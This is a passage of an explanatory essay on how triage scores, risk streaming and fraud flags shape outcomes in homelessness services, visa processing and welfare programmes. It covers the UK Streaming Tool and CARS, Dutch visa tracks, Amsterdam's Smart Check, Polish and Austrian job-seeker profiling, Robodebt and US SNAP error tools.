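The average over all cases is still 0.9 weeks, so the software has only moved the waiting from one half of the cases to the other. (This holds as long as priority has nothing to do with how long a case takes. If the claims on SSA's fast track are also quicker to handle, taking them first does reduce the average, though the slower claims wait longer than they otherwise would.)

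The gap between the two halves depends heavily on how busy the office is. The table gives average waits in weeks for an office that can handle 10 cases a week.

| Cases arriving each week | Order of arrival | Priority cases | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.64 |
| 9.5 | 1.90 | 0.18 | 3.62 |
| 9.9 | 9.90 | 0.20 | 19.60 |

A priority case waits only for the case on the caseworker's desk and any priority cases ahead of it. An ordinary case waits for every case already there and every priority case that arrives in the meantime. When five cases arrive each week, the caseworker has plenty of free time to catch up. When 9.9 arrive, she has room for only one extra case every ten weeks, and nearly all the delay falls on ordinary cases.

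If 11 cases arrive each week and half of them are priority, the priority cases still wait less than two days on average, but the ordinary backlog grows by one case a week for as long as cases keep arriving at that rate. Some people in that backlog will never be served, because they will give up or die before anyone reaches their file.

The software is the same in every row of the table, so whether a triage score matters depends on the backlog as well as the model. A ranking tool that an agency tested and found harmless in a quiet year can do serious damage after a surge in claims or a cut in staff.

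### The ranking in homelessness services

Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in early 2024 and about 22,000 units of permanent housing, most of them occupied. For years it ranked people for supportive housing by their score on the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire about housing history, health and risks that many North American cities have used. The questionnaire, which involves no AI, has 35 questions and produces a score from 0 to 17. White applicants tended to score higher than others, and the scores did not capture vulnerability well. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that the city's homelessness authority now uses the score to establish who is eligible and no longer uses it to rank people.

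Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who shape the authority's policies, and their accounts suggest that the ranking never fully controlled who got housing. Some said scores were inflated, since applicants may know that a high score leads to housing and their case managers want them housed; one spoke of "fluffed up" answers. Another said that when a politician phoned about a particular person, staff had to act whatever that person's score was. But staff can also follow guidance too closely. One interviewee worried about case managers who are rushed and don't know the history behind a guideline, so that "it's a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule".

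Workers elsewhere have sometimes reassessed a client whose score seemed wrong in order to justify a match, according to research by Karusala and colleagues cited in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). This may well help someone the questionnaire scored wrongly, but under strict ranking it also moves someone else down the queue, and that person has no way of knowing.

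In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) tried to measure how far staff in St. Louis departed from simple rules, using records from before the city had a formal ranking. They trained short decision trees, chains of a few yes-or-no questions, to predict which service each household received. The trees were wrong about 3,065 of 12,546 placements, about a quarter. In 688 of those, staff gave a household transitional housing, a longer and scarcer programme, where the trees predicted an emergency shelter. These households were less vulnerable than others with the same prediction, but the researchers estimated that they gained more from transitional housing. The staff seem to have been good at spotting who would benefit.

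Timing mattered too. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) found that when transitional housing had 4.4 more departures than usual in the previous week (one standard deviation), the odds that staff would send a household down to a shelter against the prediction were 19% lower. So two similar households could fare differently because one asked in a better week. Both results need some caution because the researchers inferred the "rule" from the placements, and staff never saw it. Some of the apparent overrides may just be cases that the trees describe badly.

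More recently, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had several language models rank St. Louis households by comparing them two at a time. The rankings changed from run to run and differed from the official scores. The official scores were poor predictors of caseworkers' actual placements, and the models' rankings were even worse.

In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked for circles, where a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can satisfy all three judgments, so the households' places depend on how the program breaks the tie. An agency can count the circles before it relies on a ranking. Five households can produce at most five circles, so a model that produces one scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 on the usual measure of consistency. A good score is not enough by itself, because the model with the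 fewest contradictions was never the most stable from one run to the next. All three models tested were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models may do better.

### Any queue needs an order

An agency can fairly answer anyone who objects to ordering as such that somebody has to come first, with or without software. Alex Ebrahimi, of the homelessness authority in the Seattle area, said that prioritisation "as we've known it" would become unnecessary once there was enough housing, according to PubliCola's *New Standards for Housing Homeless, Aimed at Addressing Racial Bias* (2022). Until then, refusing to rank people means ranking them by something else, such as the date they applied. But choosing the order is more than a clerical matter, since in the example of the 40 flats that choice moves a top-tier applicant's chance between 0.2 and 1.

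First-come order takes little work to run, and applicants can check it. In the waiting case, it gives everyone the same expected wait. But it favors people who hear about a service early and can keep asking. Governments in the US and Canada introduced coordinated systems for homelessness partly to replace it, but it can return in practice. Moon and colleagues report that callers to Toronto's shelter line rarely get a bed on their first call, and staff ask them to ring again in a few hours. A bed may then go to whoever rings just after it becomes free, which is hard on people without a charged phone.

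A lottery removes that advantage, and nobody can improve their odds by exaggerating. It gives northerners and southerners the same chance at the 40 flats. It is worse than first-come order for a waiting list, because the average wait is the same but an unlucky case can be passed over repeatedly. The main objection is that a lottery ignores need. Moon and Guha accept that lotteries and first-come queues may be fairer as procedures, but note that people may find them unacceptable when some applicants need help far more than others.

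Ordering by need answers that objection but requires someone to define need. Homelessness services usually put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often favours the patient who will gain most. Suppose one household has an 80% risk of becoming homeless again if it gets a shelter bed and 75% if it gets transitional housing, and another has risks of 50% and 20%. The first is more vulnerable, but the second gains six times as much from transitional housing. Software can estimate these risks, but someone must still decide which household should come first. The estimates may sway that decision. *Street-Level AI* recounts an experiment by Kube and colleagues (2022) in which 458 online participants chose between pairs of households. Seeing predicted risks nudged undecided participants towards the households with better prospects.

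Need is also difficult to measure. Moon and colleagues watched a Toronto shelter admit someone who had come straight from hospital and struggled on the stairs, but who reported no medical problems. The worker recorded that answer out of respect for the client and left the matter for a colleague to raise later. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) also describes research on four related questionnaires whose reliability fell over time, even when the same worker repeated the assessment. In a long queue, a person's place may therefore depend on an old and unreliable score.

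Some designs combine these approaches. The interviewees in Los Angeles discussed a proposed AI tool that would assign each person to one of three queues, for permanent supportive housing, short-term rental help or services only. Each queue would run in order of arrival, so people could learn their place in it. In a simulation on past records, the tool helped about 300 more people leave homelessness, assuming that staff always followed it. The interviewees disagreed about whether to tell people their place. One said they would want to know if they were waiting, while another thought that people who knew they faced a ten-year wait would be less willing to deal with the government. Although the order within each queue would be simple and open, anyone the software put in the services-only queue would not be waiting for housing at all.

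## How triage scores set the scrutiny a visa application gets

When a visa office sorts applications by risk, the result determines each application's place in the queue, which official opens the file, and how long that official can spend on it. It often also determines whether anyone checks the bank statement with the bank.

Triage scores can lead to different refusal rates for two equally good groups of applications, even when every official follows the rules and none treats the risk score as a reason to refuse. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 applications contain a real ground for refusal, such as a forged payslip. A quick reading catches 30 of them, and a slower reading with a document check catches 80. If an office gives one group of 1,000 the quick reading and the other the slower one, it refuses 30 people in the first group and 80 in the second.

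### Red, amber and green

From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used an automated Streaming Tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green for risk, based partly on nationality. British law normally forbids such direct discrimination, but a minister can authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities, and an authorisation was in force. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by Monckton Chambers, whose barristers challenged the tool, reports that people with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, and that officials examined their applications intensively and with more scepticism, and took longer to decide them.

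In 2017 the UK's independent chief inspector of borders warned that the Home Office's visa streaming tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", according to a later chief inspector, Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, took the Home Office to court. They argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). They also objected to feedback loops. If refusals raise a nationality's risk rating, and a high rating brings closer scrutiny, that scrutiny can lead to more refusals, which keep the rating high.

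The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), so no court ruled on whether it was lawful. One Home Office manager later told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", though this recollection is not a measure of how often red-rated applications were refused.

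### Who opens the file

In the first replacement, staff manually checked four points: whether the applicant had recently travelled to or lived in certain European countries, whether the trip would cost no more than 10% of annual income, whether the applicant or a financial sponsor had worked for the past two years, and whether the stay would last less than a month. Applications that met at least three of these were classed as "non-complex" and went to an Administrative Officer, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to an Executive Officer, one grade higher.

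Nadia Rahmani, an invented shopkeeper who has never been to Europe, wants to spend three weeks with her sister in Leeds. Her trip will cost £900 and her income is £10,000 a year, so she passes on cost, work and length of stay, and her application goes to an Administrative Officer. If she asks for five weeks at the same price, she passes only on cost and work, and it goes to an Executive Officer.

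Since November 2021, a Microsoft Access database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) has done part of the sorting. It compares details of each application with fixed rules. Some of the rules are risk profiles, which combine a nationality with other details, such as a first trip abroad and a particular employer. At the end of 2022, 41 profiles covering 21 nationalities sent matching applications to the complex route. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026), a later report from the same inspectorate, says there were more than 200 profiles for visit visas by 2025.

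One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain place. The Home Office justified it by saying that about 6% of such applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Neal's inspectors wanted narrower criteria and could not see how the profile would reduce the risk, since it required no particular check. The Home Office answered that sending the applications to an Executive Officer "is additional scrutiny", so it accepts that the route alone changes how closely someone looks at them.

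The result also depends on what staff type in. In Croydon, the staff who load applications into the system had a target of 70 a day, or one every six minutes in a seven-hour day. One member of an uploading team said they were not reading the information but "just looking for trigger words". In Liverpool, a team leader had told staff to leave out income from investments, friends and family, even if the applicant had declared it. If £3,000 of Rahmani's income comes from investments, leaving it out raises the cost of her trip from 9% to 13% of her income. Under the 2020 rule, that would move her three-week visit to the complex route. Inspectors judged that CARS had routed 96 of 100 sampled applications correctly, although caseworkers complained that errors were increasing.

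### Minutes, days and checks

At the time of Neal's inspection, Administrative Officers had to decide 40 to 50 non-complex applications a day, and Executive Officers had to decide 25 complex ones. In a seven-hour day, that allows eight to ten minutes for a non-complex application and about 17 for a complex one. By 2025 the daily benchmark for visit visas varied by group of countries, from 35 to 80 for non-complex applications and from 22 to 35 for complex ones. An official who decides 80 a day has about five minutes for each.

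The targets also encourage approval on the quick route. An Administrative Officer who doubts an application passes it to an Executive Officer, and Neal found that these applications did not count towards the Administrative Officer's target. An officer who is behind for the day therefore has a reason to grant the visa. Some Administrative Officers who handle student visas told Tuckett's inspectors that senior managers seemed to expect them to grant every non-complex application.

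Complex applicants wait longer too. The table shows what happened to 6,280 visit visa applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022.

| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days | Took longer | Undecided on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 91.94% | 7.47% | 0.58% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50.38% | 48.01% | 1.62% |
| Re-routed to complex | 529 | 29.87% | 65.97% | 4.16% |

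About one in seven of the applications that CARS first marked non-complex were re-routed. These did worst, partly because two officials had to handle each one. Applicants on every route pay the same standard fee. The Home Office had nevertheless predicted "minimal" effects on customer service in its equality assessments, and Neal's inspectors did not find that prediction reasonable.

The routes also differ in their use of extra checks, which the Home Office calls "enrichment". Staff may ask a bank or employer to confirm a document, request more evidence, or interview the applicant or sponsor. Executive Officers can order checks themselves, while Administrative Officers are supposed to do so only if a senior caseworker tells them to. Tuckett gives figures for longer-term student visas, which CARS also sorts. Between March 2024 and April 2025, CARS marked 29,402 of these applications as complex.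 Officials ordered an interview, a document check or both for about 55% of the complex applications. They granted 69% of all the complex applications and refused 23%.

The checks do find fraud. In one week, Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications sent by CARS, notably more than before the system existed. But a team that mainly checks the applications the tool sends it cannot tell how many forgeries get through on the quick route. Between January 2024 and June 2025, 36,263 document checks for visit visas received no reply, and officials had to decide on whatever evidence they already had.

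Published policy was to consider the checks before a caseworker decided on an application. A manager told Neal's inspectors that staff had changed this order for one nationality, with a senior colleague's approval. Caseworkers now looked at the application first and sent it to the checking team only if they wanted to grant it. If they wanted to refuse it, they did so without any check. A call to the bank could therefore lead to a refusal, but could not prevent one when a caseworker wrongly suspected a genuine statement.

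### Looking for an influence on the decision

Under Home Office policy, the route must not influence the outcome. Neal's inspectors checked 100 files for evidence of such influence. In 81, they were completely satisfied that there was none. In the other 19, the official had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it needed a record that an official of the right grade had made the decision. The inspectors thought the wording conflicted with the department's own guidance on confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

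The 81% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a case note shows an influence only if the official noticed it and wrote it down. Executive Officers also told the inspectors that they did not look at the CARS result. That may well be true, but an officer who handles complex applications all day knows how CARS classified a file because it was sent to her. Neither the 81% nor the officers' statements bear on the example of the two desks above, where the longer look produces the extra refusals.

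Staff had also made their own risk lists outside CARS. One centre used a shared digital notebook whose entries the inspectors considered de facto risk profiles. Some entries involved legally protected characteristics but lacked the equality assessment that every official profile must have. At one centre, caseworkers had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior colleague, and the inspectors were not satisfied that this had a legal basis. Staff at one centre sent applications from certain places to an Executive Officer even after a non-complex result. An audit of only the official tool would have missed all of these practices. The Home Office (2023) replied that it had already carried out four of the inspectorate's five recommendations, including the one to stop them.

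Neal's report does not give refusal rates by route. Those rates alone would not show how many refusals result from closer scrutiny, because complex applications may well contain more real problems. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applications at the slow desk contain a ground for refusal, against 100 of the 1,000 at the quick desk. The slow desk catches 160 and the quick desk 30. If the complex applications had gone to the quick desk, that desk would have caught 60 of the 200. So of the slow desk's 130 extra refusals, 30 come from weaker applications and 100 from closer scrutiny. The office's statistics would show only the totals of 160 and 30.

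All 100 of those refusals are correct in that each application had a real defect, but they are unfair because people with the same defects got visas from the quick desk. In practice, a longer look will also turn up misunderstandings and trivial inconsistencies that an official may mistake for deception. An interview can also clear these up, if an official arranges one.

The argument for sorting applications is that officers cannot examine them all closely. The Home Office received about 2.75 million visit visa applications in the year to June 2025. Executive Officers, whose target is 25 a day, would need about 110,000 working days to decide them all. If they took only the 21% that CARS marked complex in 2024 and early 2025, and Administrative Officers took the rest at their target of 50 a day, the total would be about 67,000. Tuckett's report accepts that CARS makes the work more efficient,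 but adds that routing "does affect the level of scrutiny an application receives". It also warns that some people will inevitably mistrust the system while its profiles stay secret. The Home Office has meanwhile extended CARS to family reunion visas, under its guidance *Complexity application routing solution* (2025).

The old complaint about feedback loops is still partly valid. The current profiles draw mainly on asylum claims by people who had received visas and on refusals for false statements or documents. How many false documents the Home Office finds depends partly on how many it checks, so checking a nationality more will tend to produce more evidence against it. The profiles leave out overstaying, which many people would expect a visa system to predict, because the Home Office does not consider its data on overstaying reliable enough.

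### The Dutch tracks

The Netherlands has published more about outcomes. Its foreign ministry has profiled applicants for short-stay visas since 2015, using variables such as nationality, gender and age, according to Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the system with the newspaper *NRC*. The software assigns each application to a fast, regular or intensive track, and the official who decides the application sees which track it was given. In February 2026 the ministry still listed the system as in use on the government's register of algorithms. *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), which the ministry commissioned from the Canadian company SigmaRed, gives median processing times of 6 days on the fast track, 7 on the regular track and 13 on the intensive track.

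The refusal rate on the intensive track fell from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%. The foreign minister gave these figures in written answers to a member of parliament, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Bruins Slot's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024), and took them as a sign that the system does not push refusals ever higher. The minister also argued that a track indicates only how much work a file is likely to need and does not decide the application, and that an official who refuses a visa must cite one of the grounds in the EU's Visa Code. This requirement stops officials from refusing people merely for being on the intensive track, but it does not protect against unequal scrutiny, because an official who spends longer on a file is more likely to find one of the permitted grounds.

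The falling average does not rule out a feedback loop for particular groups, a danger SigmaRed raised. The ministry's rules are based on a group's past refusals and its "hits", which are matches with other agencies' records, such as an asylum claim after an earlier visa. A group with a hit rate between 1% and 5% counts as a risk if officials refused more than 16% of its applications. If a bad year raises the refusal rate of a group with a 2% hit rate from 15% to 17%, it becomes a risk group, and closer checks may then keep its refusal rate above 16% after the original cause has gone.

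The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Bias experiment* (2024) tested whether the label by itself sways officials. 42 officials each decided six invented applications on paper, and the ministry varied which label each application carried. The analysis left out one application because every official approved it. For the other five, officials approved 60% with the fast label, 68% with the regular label and 61% with the intensive label, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The ministry concluded that the label had no influence.

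That conclusion is too strong. With only about 70 answers per label, the true gap between fast and intensive could plausibly be 15 percentage points in either direction. A bigger problem is that officials had the same papers whatever the label and were invited to go with their first instinct, so the experiment left out the extra time and checks that normally come with the intensive track. The result is some evidence that officials do not refuse people just because of the word "intensive", but the experiment did not test the effects of closer scrutiny.

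SigmaRed tried to estimate the effect from records of real applications. After adjusting for nationality, age, occupation and other details, it found that a favourable profile was associated with a chance of approval 87 percentage points higher, though it did not present this as cause and effect. That figure is hard to believe, because if officials approve about two-thirds of intensive-track applications, even universal approval on the fast track would leave a gap of only about 33 points. The method probably failed because it needs similar applicants with different profiles, and few exist when the ministry builds the profiles from the same details.

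SigmaRed recommended testing whether refusals rise when some applications that officials would normally approve get a high-risk profile. The minister told parliament that the ministry had already acted on this advice by repeating the paper exercise with the 42 officials.

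## How eligibility screens and fraud flags act on welfare claims

A flag on a visa application mainly changes how closely an official examines it, but a flag on a welfare claim can also stop the claimant's payments and require them to complete tasks by a deadline, before anyone has decided whether the claim is valid. If they miss the deadline, the claim may end.

### What a flag sets in motion

Suppose software misreads the year of Frank Doyle's fall as 2012, and an eligibility screen marks his claim for investigation because the dates don't fit his work history. The agency can now do any of these things without deciding the claim:

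- withhold payment until somebody has checked the file
- demand documents, such as bank statements
- call Doyle to an interview
- send an investigator to his home
- close the claim if he doesn't reply

Suppose the agency asks Doyle for six months of bank statements within 14 days. He is staying with his brother while his back heals and doesn't open the letter until day 20. By then the agency's system has closed his claim for missing information. Nobody has weighed his medical evidence, and the agency may not count the closure as a refusal. If he appeals, he will have to argue about when he got the letter instead of about his back. If he applies again, he goes to the end of the queue.

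An agency that lets only people refuse claims has not broken its rule in Doyle's case, because his claim was closed rather than refused. The rule would help him only if it also covered closures.

### The 784 wrong flags

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, 200 of which contain a serious error. Its screen correctly flags 120 of those 200 and wrongly flags 784 other claims.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
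|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 784 | 904 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,016 | 9,096 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The screen finds 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 8% of the good claims. But because good claims outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, only about 13% of its flags (120 out of 904) are right.

Suppose each flag pauses a benefit of $200 a week for four weeks while staff check the claim. The 784 people whose claims have no errors would go without a total of $627,200. Most would get the money later, but their rent may be due before then. The pause would also hold back $96,000 on the 120 claims with errors, though the claimants may be owed much of it, since an error doesn't always make the whole payment wrong. The agency could instead keep paying during the check and try to recover any overpayment afterwards.

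Suppose also that a tenth of the people flagged miss the deadline for sending documents, whether or not their claims contain an error. The agency closes about 90 claims, 78 of them good, and staff find errors in the 108 bad claims that remain. If the agency counts every closure as an error found, it will report 198 successes from 904 flags. The screen will appear to be right 22% of the time instead of 13%, and that figure will rise if more honest claimants give up. A model trained on those records would learn to flag people who don't answer letters.

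Agencies argue, with good reason, that they need screens because they can't check every claim and have to choose somehow. If an agency checked 904 claims at random, it would find about 18 errors and trouble 886 people with good claims. To find 120 errors, it would have to check 6,000 claims, including 5,880 good ones. The screen finds as many errors while checking about 5,100 fewer people with good claims.

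That calculation supports targeting the checks but not pausing payment, which is a separate choice. It also depends on the screen being as good as the example assumes. The alternative to the screen is often an experienced caseworker's suspicion, which may do better than chance. Some random checks are still useful, because a random sample of 500 unflagged claims would turn up about four of the 80 errors that the screen missed.

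### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair screen

Amsterdam tested the agencies' argument. It wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It also wanted to avoid repeating earlier Dutch scandals in which biased algorithms harmed innocent people, as Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* recounts.

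The city's model, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or racial background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit their home.

The city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", although they normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. The table compares how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, with rates calculated from Lighthouse Reports' figures.

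| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for an applicant with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was far more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were also more often right, which on its own might suggest that the model was too lenient with them (third row). Both can be true because, by the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones.

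These differences also mean that no adjustment could make every row equal. If the model flagged the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags were wrong, each group would have the same number of wrong flags per 1,000 people. But the Dutch group has more applicants per 1,000 with nothing to investigate, so each of them would be less likely to be wrongly flagged.

The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. At first, the model wrongly selected people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city retrained it, giving more weight to Western applicants whose past files had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This nearly closed the gap by nationality but widened the gap between full-time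 parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

Smart Check then replaced the staff's first screening of all new applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

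Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have produced fewer flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance in a three-month pilot. Amsterdam's experience counts against the assumption that a careful screen will do better than the staff it replaces. The city never compared the model with random selection, so its experience doesn't show that checks should be random. The staff were biased too, and had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

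### Sorting unemployed people in Poland and Austria

Some screens sort people by how much help they should get. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used one to decide who could get training, subsidised work and similar support. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how it worked. The software used eight facts from the person's record and 16 answers that a counsellor entered during an interview. It gave each answer or combination of answers between 0 and 8 points, then combined the points into two weighted totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness" to enter it. It compared these totals with fixed cut-offs and recommended one of three profiles.

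Profile II gave access to the widest range of help. People in Profile III could not use any of the regular programmes, and there were hardly any special programmes for them. According to HIIG, a German research institute, 33% of unemployed people were in Profile III, 65% in Profile II and 2% in Profile I. The counsellor made the final decision on the profile, but the unemployed person could not appeal against it.

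Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures quoted in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The 2025 study puts the rate below 4%. Almost half of counsellors had changed at least one profile, so many of them knew they could. But they had to justify any change in writing, while accepting the recommendation required no explanation, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to deal with, and in December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

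The override rate of 0.58% understates counsellors' influence on decisions because it counts only open disagreements with the software. Counsellors could also influence the profile through the answers they entered. The list of reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was that employers didn't want people without an address. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in Profile III whatever the score. Some of these hidden disagreements made things worse for the claimant. Claimants could not correct any of this because the ministry had advised counsellors to hide the answer options from them.

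The advice was partly a budget decision. The ministry adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in Profile I, 60% in Profile II and 20% in Profile III, and later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that nobody did a statistical analysis of what unemployed people needed. A counsellor who deferred to the score may have thought it was an assessment of the person in front of her. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 on the procedural ground that a statute had to specify which data the scheme used, and the government later withdrew it.

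#### Austria's advisers in court

Austria's employment service planned to introduce a similar system, AMAS, in January 2021. It estimated a person's chance of finding work from details such as age, gender, education, health and caring responsibilities, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. People in the low group would have had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

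The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December because advisers would make the final decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that ruling in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. It reasoned that the advisers' final say was not enough to justify lifting the ban, since the bank in SCHUFA had also had the final say. Even if training and instructions showed that advisers also used other information, the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the score, so it had to hear the case again.

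In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service. It found that advisers always interviewed the person before assessing their prospects, and that they were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Managers could see how often an adviser made changes and step in if someone accepted every score. The Polish system, by contrast, recorded changes in a way that discouraged counsellors from making them.

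These are sensible safeguards, but the court was partly predicting how advisers would behave. It saw "no indications" that they would rely decisively on the score. The authority had argued from expert reports that people tend to adopt such recommendations, but the court rejected this. The service had been running a pilot since late 2018, but the ban came before use became compulsory. Poland's counsellors also had the final say on paper. Figures on how often Austrian advisers changed a score, and in whose favour, would have been better evidence than the instructions they received.

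The authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The outcome would make little practical difference, because the service had to delete its work on AMAS in 2020. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the system and that today "one would probably use AI" instead, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

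### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency treats a flag as correct until the claimant disproves it. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI and was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

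The department spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight of the year. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she has no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The calculation goes wrong for anyone whose earnings rise and fall, which is common among people who need benefits for part of a year.

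People whose records showed a discrepancy got a letter asking them to disprove it or pay, according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. In the magazine's example, a woman might have needed payslips from a job she had left five years earlier. Normally an agency that wants to claim back money has to establish that someone owes it. Here the recipients did the checking, so a wrong flag made very little work for the department.

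Some people could not answer the department's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. File markers should have excluded vulnerable people or got them extra help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, which helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept sending letters to everyone else.

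*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. It stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based even partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

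Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by June 2026, when a court approved a further settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is more than the face value of all the debts.

### Food assistance and Medicaid in the United States

American states now have a strong financial reason to flag more claims. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million people buy food, and the federal government has so far paid for all the benefits. Under President Trump's tax and spending law, most states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost. The threshold is an error rate of 6%, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. On that year's figures, 35 states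 could have to pay.

Nevada's error rate was about 6.5% in 2025, and if it doesn't get below the 6% threshold, the state will owe about $50 million a year, according to The Nevada Independent. That is 5% of the benefits, so the total must be about $1 billion. Nevada therefore needs to remove a little over $5 million of errors a year to save $50 million.

Nevada spent about $1 million on software that scores potential errors by risk so that staff can check the likeliest ones first. The vendor, SAS, reported that the software helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. At that pace, it would help them find about $1.6 million a year, less than a third of what Nevada needs. The state also now requires proof of rent and utility costs and reviews eligibility twice a year instead of once.

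Extra demands for proof can lower the error rate even when they harm eligible people. The main rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, as the finance expert Michael Ryan told Blake. If a household entitled to $400 a month receives $460, the extra $60 counts as an error. If the state instead closes the case because a rent receipt never arrived, the household loses its $400, but the main rate does not rise. A separate measure covers wrongful denials, but the new penalties depend on the main rate.

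Michigan uses a tool called MiCARA to look for errors before staff approve a case. In three months, it made 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. A spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision", but that statement doesn't cover how long a flag will delay a household's food benefits. Nevada has said that its software has not led to wrongful denials or delays.

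Michigan has particular reason to publish its false-flag rate because its earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. The state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. A smaller share of flags were wrong in the hypothetical screen above, which only flagged claims for staff to check.

Other states are buying similar software. West Virginia is adopting the same system as Nevada and expects it to be fully working by early 2027, and Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning. Advocates see little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

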